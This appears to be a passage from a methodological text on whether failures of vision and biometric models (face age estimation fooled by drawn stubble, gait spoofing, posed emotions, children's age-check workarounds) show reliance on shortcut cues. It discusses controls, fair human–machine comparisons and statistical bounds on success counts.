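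In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested seven models. Three were built to analyse faces (FairFace, MiVOLO and ViT-Age), and two were vision-language models further trained to sort faces by age (SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2). The other two, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, are general models that answer questions about pictures, and the researchers asked them to give the person's age as a single number. The researchers counted a person as accepted if the model estimated an age of 13 or over, because 13 is the minimum age on many online services, including Instagram and Facebook.

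The faces came from three public datasets, UTKFace, Adience and one also called FairFace. For the main test, the researchers used only faces of children who should be rejected. However, one age band in Adience runs from 8 to 13, so some of these children may have been 13, and a model would be right to accept them. A program drew stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick onto each face, using points such as the corners of the mouth to place it. The researchers kept the drawings crude to approximate what a child could do with a marker or ordinary cosmetics. All the results concern these edited images, as no child wore any of the disguises.

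The table gives the share of correct rejections that each change turned into acceptances. Each range runs from the dataset with the lowest share to the one with the highest.

| Model | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye make-up | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 7.6–30.3% | 3.9–6.9% | 1.1–7.4% | 1.8–4.9% |
| MiVOLO | 42.5–61.4% | 7.5–13.2% | 8.7–22.4% | 0.6–1.5% |
| ViT-Age | 10.1–37.3% | 0.8–6.5% | 0.8–12.8% | 1.1–8.4% |
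| SigLIP2 | 11.3–21.0% | 17.8–39.5% | 2.1–7.8% | 1.3–5.4% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 14.4–23.6% | 9.7–17.7% | 1.7–3.7% | 2.6–4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.4–16.5% | 7.1–10.7% | 1.8–4.2% | 1.5–3.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.2–7.3% | 0.1–3.4% | 0.1–1.3% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Average | 20.8% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

The models were vulnerable to different cues. Stubble fooled MiVOLO far more often than lipstick did, while the reverse was true of SigLIP2. A model's accuracy on ordinary faces was little guide to how easily it could be fooled. ViT-Age and LLaVA-1.6 had similar average errors, 3.3 and 3.2 years, but stubble flipped up to 37.3 per cent of ViT-Age's correct rejections and up to 7.3 per cent of LLaVA-1.6's.

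The flip rate also depends on how close the original estimates were to 13. On UTKFace, stubble raised Qwen2.5-VL's estimates by an average of 3.3 years and the FairFace model's by only 1.8. But it flipped slightly fewer of Qwen2.5-VL's correct rejections, 16.5 per cent compared with 19.0 per cent for the FairFace model.

Some changes made a model more accurate, which a flip rate doesn't measure. On UTKFace, the drawn moustache flipped only 0.6 per cent of MiVOLO's correct rejections, but the share of children the model correctly rejected rose from 80.4 to 86.7 per cent. With the moustache added, MiVOLO must therefore have rejected about a third of the children it had wrongly accepted. It probably didn't use the moustache as a sign of adulthood, even if a person would.

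Sarridis and colleagues also broke down the FairFace results, averaged across the seven models, by race and gender. Stubble flipped 24.0 per cent of correct rejections for Indian children and 23.7 per cent for Black children, compared with 13.9 per cent for East Asian children. Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four changes, but the difference was small for stubble (19.2 against 17.9 per cent) and the moustache (2.0 against 1.9). It was larger for eye make-up (4.8 against 2.4) and lipstick (10.2 against 7.8). These figures have no confidence intervals, and they don't show whether the models give the cue more weight in some groups or start with higher estimates for them.

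### What the age study controlled for

The study's main strength is that each altered picture differs from its original only in the drawing, so pose, lighting and identity cannot explain a flip. The researchers also gave 95 per cent confidence intervals for the main flip rates and repeated the test on three datasets.

They did not include a neutral control change, such as a similar amount of dark speckling on the forehead, so the published figures are flip rates, not cue effects. The moustache is a partial substitute for this control. It also put an artificial dark mark on the face, but flipped only 2.5 per cent of correct rejections on average, so the models do not accept a child merely because of a mark. However, a moustache covers less of the face than stubble and may itself be a cue for adulthood, so subtracting its flip rate would not give a proper cue effect.

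The researchers did not run a suppression test either. They could have removed the beards or make-up from pictures of young adults and counted how many the models then rejected. The study shows that stubble can make a model judge a child to be over the age limit, but not how much the models depend on facial hair to recognise adults.

The researchers also did not ask people to judge the altered faces. The datasets supply the children's ages, so people aren't needed to establish the right answer, but their judgements would show whether the drawings mislead them too. This matters most for a second set of pictures, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. Its realistic beards flipped 36.3 per cent of correct rejections, compared with 20.8 per cent for the drawn stubble, and its moustaches flipped 15.7 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the drawn ones. A child with a convincing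 beard may look older to anyone. The generator may also have changed the skin or the shape of the jaw while adding the beard, so these pictures, though more realistic, may be less well controlled.

Stubble drawn on a real face with a marker could work better or worse than either version, since it can smudge, shine or follow the face unevenly. Sarridis and colleagues leave tests with physically altered faces to future work. They also note that a complete age check may combine the estimate from the face with other signals, such as account activity, which could catch some of these errors.

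### Retraining on altered faces

The researchers also tested a remedy. They kept each model's image-processing layers unchanged and trained a small new classifier on the output to separate underage from older faces. The training pictures included some children with the drawn changes. BPA was the most successful of the five training methods they compared. It groups similar training pictures into clusters and adjusts each cluster's weight so that pictures that break the usual pattern count more.

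MiVOLO originally rejected only 29.8 per cent of the children in the FairFace dataset with drawn-on stubble, its worst result among the four changes. Ordinary training raised the worst result to 59.2 per cent, and BPA raised it to 93.0 per cent, when the altered pictures equalled 1 per cent of the underage training pictures. BPA also gave the best worst-case result for the other six models at this level, but other methods sometimes did better with more altered pictures.

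Part of the gain may not be real, because the researchers drew on the faces of children but not of older people. In the training pictures, a drawn moustache therefore always went with the answer "underage". Plumb and colleagues warn about the same problem with grey boxes. If every training picture with a box also contains a tennis racket, the classifier can learn to treat the box as a sign of a racket. In the same way, the new classifiers could have learned that artificial stubble means a child.

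The test could not reveal this, because it used the same four drawings and contained only underage faces. A classifier that rejected everybody would have scored 100 per cent. A fairer test would add older people with and without the drawings, and changes absent from the training data.

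## Which cues people can learn to fake

In the age study, a program drew the stubble, so every altered face carried the cue. People who change their own appearance or behaviour may fail to produce the cue at all. A moustache takes seconds to draw and most people can smile on request, but a way of walking is a habit built up over years. Asking people to fake a cue therefore tests both their control over the cue and the model's response to it. If attempts without the cue never succeed, then

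success rate = share of attempts in which the person produces the cue × share of those attempts that fool the model

A success rate of 10 per cent could mean that people produce the cue every time and the model is wrong one time in ten, or that people produce the cue one time in ten and the model is wrong whenever they do. In the second case, the model relies entirely on the cue but looks robust because few people can produce it. Testers can tell these cases apart by measuring the cue separately or by adding it with editing software.

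How hard a cue is to fake also depends on how exact the imitation has to be. A child who wants to pass for 13 or over only has to resemble some older person, while someone impersonating a particular person has to match that person. Hiding a cue can be easier than either. The Marines who somersaulted past the detector only had to avoid moving like people walking.

### Wearing another person's clothes

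Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. Some systems use video, and others use an accelerometer, a sensor in a phone or on the body that measures acceleration. Results for one kind do not necessarily apply to the other. For example, a long coat changes what a camera records but may hardly affect an accelerometer.

Many video-based gait recognition systems reduce the walker to a silhouette, which removes the colour of a coat but keeps its shape. In *Can gait biometrics be spoofed?*, Hadid, Bustard and Nixon (2012) describe their study as the first to test whether wearing a target's clothing can fool gait recognition. They tested two leading methods of the time on recordings made at the University of Southampton. In a more detailed follow-up, *Gait biometrics under spoofing attacks*, Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues (2015) report that people can fool silhouette-based systems by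 copying a target's clothing and by choosing a target of similar build.

Copying the target's clothing is an imitation test. If a system meant to recognise people by their walk identifies someone as the target because of a borrowed coat, it is probably using a shortcut. A coat can also hide the legs or change how someone walks, so a good control would be an equally long coat with a different outline. Choosing a target of similar build is not an imitation test, because the attacker does not change anything. A person might confuse the two silhouettes too. To separate the effects of build and clothing, testers could first compare the attacker with the target while both wear their own clothes, and then add the copied clothing.

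A system meant to recognise gait may instead rely on height and shoulder width. People cannot easily change their build, so such a system may be hard to fool by acting even if it fails to recognise gait. Hadid and colleagues also tested an early defence against copied clothing and call the results promising. Their experiments predate the widespread use of deep neural networks for gait recognition, so they do not show how easily clothing would fool a current system.

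### Copying a walk from a graph

In *Gait analysis*, Stang (2007) asked 13 men at a Norwegian college to copy five walks while carrying an accelerometer in their right pocket. The men were given a short description of each walk but no demonstration. As they walked, a large screen graphed their acceleration over the target's. They had 15 five-second attempts at each walk and got a score out of 100 after each attempt.

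The score used the overall strength of the acceleration at each moment:

R = √(X² + Y² + Z²)

where X, Y and Z are the forward, vertical and sideways readings. Stang calculated the correlation ρ between the target's values of R and the participant's. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The score was 100 × |ρ|.

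To choose a pass mark, Stang walked 150 times and scored each walk against a recording of his natural walk. His median score was 50.7, so he set the mark at 50 and accepted that the system would reject him about half the time. The table shows how often the participants scored above 50.

| Walk to copy | Men who passed at least once, out of 13 | Passes, out of 195 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Two slow, ordinary steps | 4 | 4 |
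| Three ordinary steps | 6 | 17 |
| Stang's natural walk | 7 | 19 |
| Fast, shuffling steps from side to side | 5 | 7 |
| Slow walk with "oscillating" knees | 3 | 9 |

Stang concluded that it seems rather easy to learn to walk like someone else, although he warned that 13 participants and one target were too few to be sure. Seven of the 13 participants passed as the target at least once, but each had 15 attempts, and just under 10 per cent of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, about 79 per cent of people would pass at least once in 15 attempts without learning anything.

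The actual share was lower because one man accounted for nine of the 19 passes. He also passed six times on the three ordinary steps and three times on the shuffling steps. Stang suspects he was a "wolf", the biometrics term for someone unusually good at impersonating others.

The evidence of learning was mixed. On Stang's natural walk, scores trended upward for seven men and stayed flat or trended downward for six. Across all five walks, scores above 40 became clearly more common over the 15 attempts, scores above 50 slightly more common, and scores above 60 slightly less common. Stang suggests that the men got tired. He also noticed that a bad score often followed a good one, and suspects that success made them anxious. However, a lower score is likely to follow an unusually good one by chance alone.

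Stang also did not report how often the men would have passed while walking normally, so it is unclear how many of the 19 passes came from imitation. Recording several ordinary walks from each man before showing him the graphs would have provided a baseline.

Another difficulty with the scoring is that the program did not align the recordings in time, so someone who copied the walk perfectly but started half a step late could get a low score. Stang acknowledges that without the graphs, people would nearly always have scored badly, even with an identical walk. The men may therefore have learned to keep time with a graph as much as to walk like Stang. The program also treated positive and negative correlations alike, so someone whose acceleration fell whenever Stang's rose could score as highly as someone who matched him.

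### Why longer training did not help

Mjaaland reached a different conclusion after training people for longer. His master's thesis, *Gait Mimicking* (2009), also used accelerometer data, but with a more accurate system. The system's equal error rate was 6.2 per cent with 50 people, compared with 26 per cent for Stang's. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly rejects the right person as often as it wrongly accepts someone else. Stang's figure includes people who were trying to imitate him, so the two are not strictly comparable.

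Seven people practised imitating a target, with video and statistical analysis as feedback. According to Lyu, Cai and Wang (2022), in *Continuous Authentication against Collusion Attacks*, six of them imitated one target over a short period, and the seventh trained for six weeks and made 60 attempts.

*The Plateau* (2010), a paper by Mjaaland and colleagues, reports that the participants showed few signs of learning and that most got worse over time. They could adopt simple details of the target's walk, but when they changed several characteristics at once, their own walk tended to become uneven and mechanical.

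The paper's title refers to a limit on how closely a person can match the target's walk. With practice, the measured distance between the two walks may fall at first, but then it levels off. The imitation succeeds only if the distance levels off below the system's acceptance threshold. The thesis reports such a limit for six of the seven participants.

The difference in the systems' accuracy helps to reconcile the two studies. A less accurate system has to accept a wider range of walks to recognise the right person often enough, so the same imitator could pass one system and fail another. The studies also used different standards of success. Stang counted people who passed at least once, while Mjaaland looked for steady improvement. Someone could meet Stang's standard by luck, for example by passing twice in 15 attempts, without improving.

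The two studies also gave participants different feedback. Stang's participants could adjust their steps while watching a live graph, while Mjaaland's had to translate video and statistics into movement. According to Lyu and colleagues, Mjaaland also criticised Stang for taking all five walks from one person, sampling the acceleration too slowly, and using five-second recordings, in which a stable gait is hard to establish. Testing both kinds of feedback on the same system would show how much of the disagreement comes from the feedback.

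*The Plateau* calls the limit physiologically predetermined, but the evidence for this is weak. Seven people stopped improving, or never improved at all, under one training programme, and a better programme might have taken them further. The thesis also found signs that one person can have several plateaus, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed limit. Lyu and colleagues say these data are too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

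Acting experience does not seem to make gait easy to copy. Lyu and colleagues describe a study by Muaaz in which five mime artists imitated ordinary smartphone users, first walking behind them and then beside them. The researchers concluded that copying another person's gait is difficult. In 29 per cent of attempts, the mime artists lost the regularity of their own steps. Participants in Mjaaland's study also walked unevenly, and the similarity suggests that consciously controlling a movement may disturb it.

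A failed imitation reveals little about which features the model uses. The model may respond to one simple feature of the walk, such as its rhythm, which the imitator lost while concentrating on his knees. Testers could check this by measuring the rhythm in each attempt, or by changing only the rhythm in a recording and running the model on the result.

### Training a whole group to walk alike

Lyu and colleagues made the task easier by choosing a walk that everyone could learn, instead of asking people to copy somebody's natural gait. They recruited 20 members of an honour guard and designed a walk between a goose step and an ordinary gait. The instructions gave exact values for things such as speed, stride length and foot height. Each guard practised for an hour a day over three months, with joint sessions on Mondays.

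The researchers then treated each guard in turn as the rightful user and the other 19 as attackers. The equal error rate was 39 per cent, where 50 per cent would be chance. The same system's rate was 14.9 per cent on a public collection of recordings of ordinary walkers. When the guards did their usual goose step, the rate was above 45 per cent.

This shows that people can make their walks very hard for one system to tell apart. But the target was cooperating and had given up his own natural walk, so the result does not show that the guards could imitate a stranger. The guards were also all the same sex, similar in age, height and weight, and already used to marching in step. The 14.9 per cent comes from different people, so some of the difference may reflect these similarities rather than the three months of training. The researchers could have measured this by testing the same guards in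 their ordinary walks.

The result also depends on what the system measures. The system that the guards confused compared the size of the acceleration. Lyu and colleagues then built one that uses changes in the direction of the acceleration over several steps, and report that attackers succeeded much less often against it. The guards' walks were therefore similar in the size of the acceleration but still differed in how its direction changed.

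### Posing an emotion

Facial expressions are much easier to control than gait. In 2021, a team led by Alexa Hagerty of the University of Cambridge launched Emojify, a website where people could try to fool an emotion-recognition model through their own webcams. In Goethe-Institut's *We Cannot Begin to Talk About Benefits*, Hagerty explains that players of one game, "Fake Smile", had to trick the model by moving quickly through different expressions. Walsh reports in *The perils of AI emotion recognition* that fooling the system was not hard, and includes a picture of himself posing a "smile" for it.

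A model that applies its label to a posed smile is correct if the label means "this person is smiling", but may be wrong if it means "this person is happy", since the player can smile without feeling happy. The game therefore mainly tests whether the model can infer feelings from expressions, and a model that recognised every smile perfectly would still fail it.

Hagerty traces that step to the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere express six basic emotions (joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust) in the same way. She says researchers have increasingly challenged this theory. A posed smile shows that an expression doesn't always reveal a feeling, but it doesn't show how often the two differ when nobody is posing. To measure that, researchers would need to record people's faces in ordinary situations, ask them how they feel, and compare their answers with the model's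 output.

Posed expressions are also hard to confirm as fooling examples. A player who fakes a smile knows she isn't happy, but a stranger who sees only her face may make the same mistake as the model. The picture may not contain enough information to show how she feels. To check this, researchers could ask viewers to describe the expression and then, separately, to say whether they can tell how the person feels.

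A second game, "Wink/Blink", asked players to tell winks from blinks in a series of images. Hagerty says that an emotion-recognition model cannot do this because it does not understand context. The game lets people experience how much context matters, but it tests only the players. To test the claim directly, researchers could give people and the model the same clips, once with the surrounding scene and once with only the face.

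How easily people can fake an expression matters most when they have a reason to do it. Hagerty mentions that emotion recognition is used in hiring and airport security. A job applicant who knows that a program is scoring her expressions can smile more, while one who doesn't know may lose out even though both feel the same. Companies also use the technology to test reactions to their products. Customers have less reason to pretend, but the program may still misread a sincere expression.

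### Separating disguises from other ways round an age check

Age checks give untrained people a practical reason to work out which cues a model uses. Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026) reports a survey of 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16, carried out in September and October 2025. Forty-six per cent thought age checks were easy to get round, and 32 per cent said they had done so in the previous two months. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports a survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17, carried out for the UK government in May 2026. Thirty-nine per cent said they had got round a check at some point, and another 14 per cent said they had tried and failed.

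These totals include many ways of getting past a check that don't involve a face. The percentages in the two columns below are not comparable because they come from different groups of children.

| Method | Internet Matters, share of all children | BMG Research, share of children who got round a check by posing as someone old enough |
|---|---|---|
| False date of birth | 13% | 45% |
| Someone else's login | 9% | Not listed |
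| Someone else's device | 8% | Not listed |
| Virtual private network (VPN), which can hide a user's location | 7% | Separate question |
| Someone else's identity document | 6% | 11% a relative's, 5% another person's |
| Random photo in a facial age check | 3% | Not listed |
| Altered images or disguises | Not listed | 6% |

Entering a false date of birth can get someone past a form, but it doesn't involve a vision model. If a child shows the camera a photo of an adult, the model may estimate the adult's age correctly, and the system fails because it doesn't check whose face it is. Only the last row of the table clearly involves changing facial cues, and it combines edited pictures with physical disguises.

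In BMG Research's survey, 24 per cent of all children had got round a check by posing as someone else. Six per cent of that group, or about 1.4 per cent of all children, had used an altered image or a disguise. Twenty-six per cent of all children had encountered a facial age check. Even if everyone who used an altered image or a disguise did so in a facial check, they would be only about one in 18 of the children who had encountered one. The survey did not count the disguises that failed, so this figure is not a fooling rate. Children may also have under-reported or exaggerated what they did.

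The best-known disguise, drawn-on facial hair, came up in seven focus groups in February 2026, with 23 children and 21 parents in total, but does not appear in the Internet Matters survey figures. A summary on the Internet Matters website nevertheless gives it as an example of how the 32 per cent got round checks. Gioino (2026) reports that a false birthday was the most common method, although the article is headlined *Gen Alpha is using makeup to pass age verification tech online*. AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, says in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that Internet Matters confirmed that the facial-hair accounts came only from the focus groups.

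### Whether the moustache made the difference

One mother in the focus groups said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and that the check had estimated his age as 15. But another 12-year-old boy, who did not mention a disguise, said a face check had also estimated his age as 15. Without the same system's estimate of the first boy's bare face, no one can tell whether the moustache had any effect.

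Ordinary errors may explain why some children believe a disguise fooled an age check. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that even the best systems are wrong by an average of about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18. One supplier, Yoti, claims an average error of 1.2 years for children aged 6 to 12. Individual errors can be much larger than the average, and a child who gets one while wearing a disguise is likely to credit the disguise. In the age study, a drawn moustache rarely got a child past the limit.

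Whether a faked cue works also depends on the age limit. POST explains that services often set the pass mark above the legal limit to allow for errors. A service for adults may ask for further proof from anyone who looks younger than 25. A cue that adds three years to an estimate could get a 12-year-old past a limit of 13, but wouldn't help a 15-year-old facing a pass mark of 25 unless the original estimate was already far too high.

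AVPA argues that if these disguises work, the fault lies with poor deployments and not with facial age estimation itself. It says a drawn moustache or a cartoon character should not defeat credible liveness detection, which checks whether a real person is in front of the camera. This is reasonable for the cartoon character, but a child with a drawn moustache is a real person, and confirming that does not prevent the moustache from affecting the age estimate. The system would also have to detect the drawing or be insensitive to it. AVPA represents the companies that sell these checks, and its response does not include test results that would settle the question.

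### How children guess what a model uses

For *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026) held five focus groups with 15 Australians aged 12 to 16. The groups met between December 2025 and February 2026, just after Australia banned children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The researchers distinguish between false information, such as an invented birthday; technical workarounds, such as a new account; and attempts to change the image a facial age check receives.

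The children described make-up, costume beards, lighting and facial expressions as ways to fool facial checks. Nansen and colleagues argue that the children had realised a disguise can affect a model without looking realistic to a person. The children got their ideas from their own attempts, friends, rumours and social media. In the UK, BMG Research likewise found that at least half of the children who had got round any kind of check had learned how from friends or others their own age, while only 21 per cent had worked it out themselves.

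Collecting people's accounts is an efficient way to find possible cues, but a poor way to test them. People tend to repeat a story about a ridiculous disguise that worked, and have little reason to mention one that failed. Some of the accounts were also second-hand. One 14-year-old boy said he had passed after changing both the lighting and his expression, so either change, or neither, may have been responsible.

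The platforms' uneven enforcement makes the stories even harder to interpret. Several children said they had kept their accounts without passing any check, or had got them back a few days after losing them. If someone tries a disguise and still has an account a week later, the disguise may not be the reason. The children saw only whether they had access, whereas players of the pedestrian game could watch the detector's score change as they moved.

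Some of the children's ideas are precise enough to test. One boy had heard that the system treats anyone with any facial hair as an adult. The age study does not support such a simple rule, but his suggestion was still a useful lead.

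## Deciding whether a failure shows a shortcut

A real failure, such as a disguise getting a child past an age check or a detector missing a player behind a stop sign, does not by itself show that the model relies on a shortcut. That conclusion depends on several premises, any of which may be false.

| Premise | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a wrong answer | The picture is ambiguous or the label is wrong | Ask people who did not make the picture what it shows |
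| People got it right from the same picture | The picture lacked the necessary information, and people knew the answer from elsewhere | Show people exactly what the model received |
| Only the suspected cue changed | The alteration made the picture strange in general | Compare with a control change |
| The effect recurs in new cases | Chance, or a search that kept only the successes | State the prediction, then count the results on new pictures |
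| The model should not rely on the cue | The cue is legitimate evidence | Define the task beforehand, and see whether the cue changes people's answers too |

### Whether the model is wrong

People who search for pictures that confuse a model often find ones that confuse other people too, as the many ambiguous pairs in CATS4ML showed. A picture can be ambiguous even if most of a small group of viewers recognise the object in it. If only half of all people could recognise the object, at least seven of ten viewers would still do so 17 per cent of the time, but at least nine would do so only 1 per cent of the time. An organiser who accepts seven out of ten will therefore let some ambiguous pictures through, and should ask more people about any picture that matters to the conclusion.

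The viewers' wrong answers are also worth recording, because if several viewers independently give the same wrong answer as the model, the picture itself may be misleading.

### A person under a box

Suppose a person crosses a yard under a cardboard box, as two of the Marines did, and the detector reports nobody. If the box covers the whole body, the camera records only a box, and a stranger shown a single frame will also say "a box". The failure may matter a great deal to whoever is guarding the yard, but it doesn't show that the detector learned the wrong rule, because the box hid the evidence that a person was there.

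The answer may change if viewers see the video, because boxes do not normally cross yards by themselves. Many detectors process one frame at a time, so they get no information about movement. If people recognise the person in the video but not in the separate frames, the system lacks information it needs, which its designers could provide by using a model that processes several frames together.

If the person's feet stick out and strangers recognise a person in the still frame, the frame still contains some evidence of a person. The detector may still have failed because it is poor at recognising partly hidden objects of any kind. Investigators who suspect that it relies on an upright, walking body should test that without the box. They could film the same person crouching and standing in full view, and push a coat on a wheeled stand across the yard to see whether the detector reports a person.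 To measure the effect of the box, they could place it beside the person, then over the legs, then over the head and shoulders, and ask strangers whether they see a person in each frame.

In *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception*, Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues (2019) give examples of both kinds of failure. They trained a neural network to track coins in videos of a professional magician. When a coin was out of sight, the person labelling the training frames clicked where she thought it was, so the network learned to make the same guess. In two tricks, both the network and a typical spectator would wrongly place the coin in the closed fist, because it was hidden for most of the sleight of hand and neither had the evidence to do better.

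In another clip the magician deliberately performed one of these tricks badly, so that a spectator could see the coin fly from one hand to the other. The network missed it and still placed the coin in the fist. The researchers' explanation is that the network had learned to detect circles, and the coin, seen edge-on, looked like a rod. A person could use the visual evidence that the network missed, so a faulty rule is a plausible explanation. But this is only one clip, and the researchers did not test their explanation, for example by showing the network a visible coin at different angles. They also judged for themselves which tricks would fool a person, and trained the network on frames from the same videos it later tracked.

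### Performance, competence and a fair comparison

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when a difference between people and machines reflects a deep difference in ability and when it is superficial. He borrows cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is what a person or system can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives an extreme example, in which someone's failure to read while their view is blocked does not show that they cannot read.

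To say that a model uses a shortcut is to make a claim about its competence, the rule it has learned, but a failure is evidence about its performance. Success is also evidence about performance, since a model that labels people as builders based on their hats can do well on ordinary photographs without being able to recognise builders.

Defenders of a model may use the distinction to excuse every failure. They should have to name the obstacle, remove it, and show that the model then succeeds. For example, if someone blames a missed pedestrian on a blurred picture, investigators can repeat the test with a sharp one. If the detector still misses the person, blur doesn't explain the failure.

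A fair comparison gives people and the model the same picture, at the same resolution and with the same cropping, along with similar instructions and possible answers. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra task demands can hide a model's abilities. For example, a model may recognise a flamingo but fail because it answers in a full sentence when the scoring program expects one word.

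*Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations* (2022) shows how much test conditions can differ between people and networks. The researchers scrambled small photographs from 100 categories and compared three neural networks with people. When the researchers cut the pictures into blocks and shuffled them, the people recognised every object, while the networks' accuracy ranged from about 17 to 46 per cent. But there were only two participants, and both had co-written the paper. They chose from five options, so they would have scored 20 per cent by guessing, compared with 1 per cent if choosing among 100 categories. They also had unlimited time and saw the same few images under several kinds of scrambling, which the researchers acknowledge may have let them remember some.

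The networks also had advantages, since the researchers trained them on 50,000 pictures scrambled in the same way as the test pictures, while the people practised on 17. In one condition, which flattened each picture into a line of pixels, the people did worse than the networks. The results may well reflect a real difference in how people and networks recognise objects, but the study does not reliably measure the size of that difference.

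Some differences in knowledge between people and models cannot be removed. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm trained to tell pedestrians from street signs cannot be expected to know what the signs say, while a driver cannot set aside what she knows about how pedestrians look and behave. A viewer who sees two feet under a box and infers that a person is inside uses similar knowledge. If the detector is supposed to find people in disguise, lacking this knowledge is a weakness, but it is different from relying on a shortcut.

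Investigators may also expect too much of people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Investigators can avoid this by measuring how well people do on the altered pictures. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that human bias can also affect how researchers interpret a model's results. For example, an investigator may think the model is relying on the hat because she would have noticed it herself, when the model is responding to a patch of yellow.

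### Whether only the cue changed

An alteration can damage a picture without removing any particular cue. In the scrambling study, moving half the pixels at random reduced ResNet101's accuracy from 72.1 to 37.5 per cent, even though the network had trained on pictures scrambled in this way. This drop doesn't show that the network relied on a shortcut.

The cue effect corrects for such damage by subtracting the flip rate for a control change. If investigators predicted a particular wrong answer, such as "construction worker", they should also check how often the control change produces it, because some models give the same answer to many damaged pictures.

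Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, a preprint on how cues affect image classifiers, describe unusually detailed checks on their edits. They used datasets that store the background and the object as separate layers, so they could replace one without changing the other. In these pictures, they allowed an average change of at most one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale outside the edited area. They also inspected 100 random pairs for each dataset and editing method, looking for damaged objects, visible seams and traces of the cue. If more than 5 per cent failed, they revised the method and inspected again.

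As a control, they replaced a background with another of the same category, much as Xiao and colleagues had done. They call this a sham edit.

### When removing a cue comes too late

In Wang and Lu's preprint, subtitled *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, the removal that stops working takes place inside the network, after the model has already processed the cue. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily undermine suppression tests, which assume that a cue stops influencing the model once it is gone.

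A neural network processes a picture in layers. Each layer calculates new values from those of the layer before, and many of these values correspond roughly to places in the picture. Wang and Lu ran the same classifier on an original picture and on a version without the cue. They then returned to the original run, replaced the values at the cue's location in one layer with those from the cue-free run, and ran the remaining layers. They repeated this separately for each of 17 layers or blocks in the network ResNet-50 and 13 in the network ViT-B/16.

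They measured how much of the cue's effect each replacement removed:

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

All three scores are for the category that the model chose for the original picture. If the score is 8 for the original, 4 without the cue and 5 after the replacement, W is 3/4, so the replacement removed three-quarters of the effect. The researchers call a cue locked in once W stays at or below 0.20 for three layers in a row.

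The experiments used UrbanCars and Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Across the two datasets and two networks, 86 to 93 per cent of cases reached lock-in, typically 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network. Before lock-in, the difference between the two runs had usually spread beyond the cue's original location. By lock-in, other parts of the network carried enough of the cue's influence that changing the values at its original location had little effect.

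Some of this lock-in is inevitable, because the standard version of ViT-B/16 collects its answer in a separate set of values that does not correspond to any place in the picture. By the end of the last layer, changing the values at the cue's location can no longer affect the answer. How early lock-in begins is more informative. The researchers found that replacing a larger area delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. They do not claim that the cue's influence becomes irreversible, since a broader change to the network might still remove it.

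A suppression test avoids the problem because it gives the model a picture that never contained the cue. The study uses such a run as its reference. It also includes only cases in which removing the cue lowered the model's score by at least 0.5, so every case had already shown an effect in a suppression test. The results therefore do not refute suppression tests, but they suggest some precautions.

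Testers should start a new run for each altered picture, especially with video models that carry information from one frame to the next. If a player takes off a hat halfway through a clip, the model may still be using what it calculated from the earlier frames. This is an inference from Wang and Lu's result, since they tested only still pictures, but filming a separate clip without the hat easily avoids the risk.

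Testers should also remove the whole cue. The researchers trained an additional module to replace the values at the cue's location before lock-in occurs. They measured the cue's remaining influence on a scale where 0 means that the output matches the cue-free run and 1 means that it is as far from that run as the original output was. On Waterbirds, the remaining influence was 0.15 when the module had an accurate outline of the background. It rose to 0.61 when the outline left out 40 per cent of the background in scattered patches, but only to 0.26 when the outline was 40 per cent too large. This experiment changed values inside the network, but a few visible scraps of a cue could weaken an ordinary suppression test in the same way. Covering too much, however, may hide evidence that the model should use.

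Correcting for one cue can make another more influential. When the researchers corrected for only the background or only the nearby object in UrbanCars pictures, the influence of the other rose by more than 0.05 in 11.8 per cent of cases. Testers who suspect two cues should therefore remove each separately and then both together.

In one of the preprint's comparisons, removing the cue from the picture itself left a puzzlingly large remainder of 0.36 on Waterbirds and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Since the cue-free run also starts from a picture without the cue, the remainder should be close to zero unless the two removals differed, for example in the replacement background. The researchers take this as evidence that removing a cue from the picture is not the same as correcting for it inside the network. The comparison is a reason to try several replacement backgrounds and report how much the results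 vary, but it is not good evidence against suppression tests.

### What a count of successes can show

If a trick works eight times in eight attempts, its true success rate could still be well below 100 per cent. To find the lowest plausible rate, testers can ask what value of *p* would produce eight successes in a row only 5 per cent of the time:

*p*⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

If all eight attempts to fool a model succeed, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/8), or about 69 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is unlikely if several people use the same trick. Suppose eight players use four disguises, two players to each, and every disguise either always works or never does. The second player to use a disguise then adds no information, so there are effectively four attempts, and the lower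 bound falls to 0.05^(1/4), or about 47 per cent. The Marines' eight wins have the same problem, because in at least two pairs both Marines used the same method.

A run of failures needs the same care. If nobody fools the model in 60 independent attempts, the upper bound is the value of *p* for which 60 failures in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049

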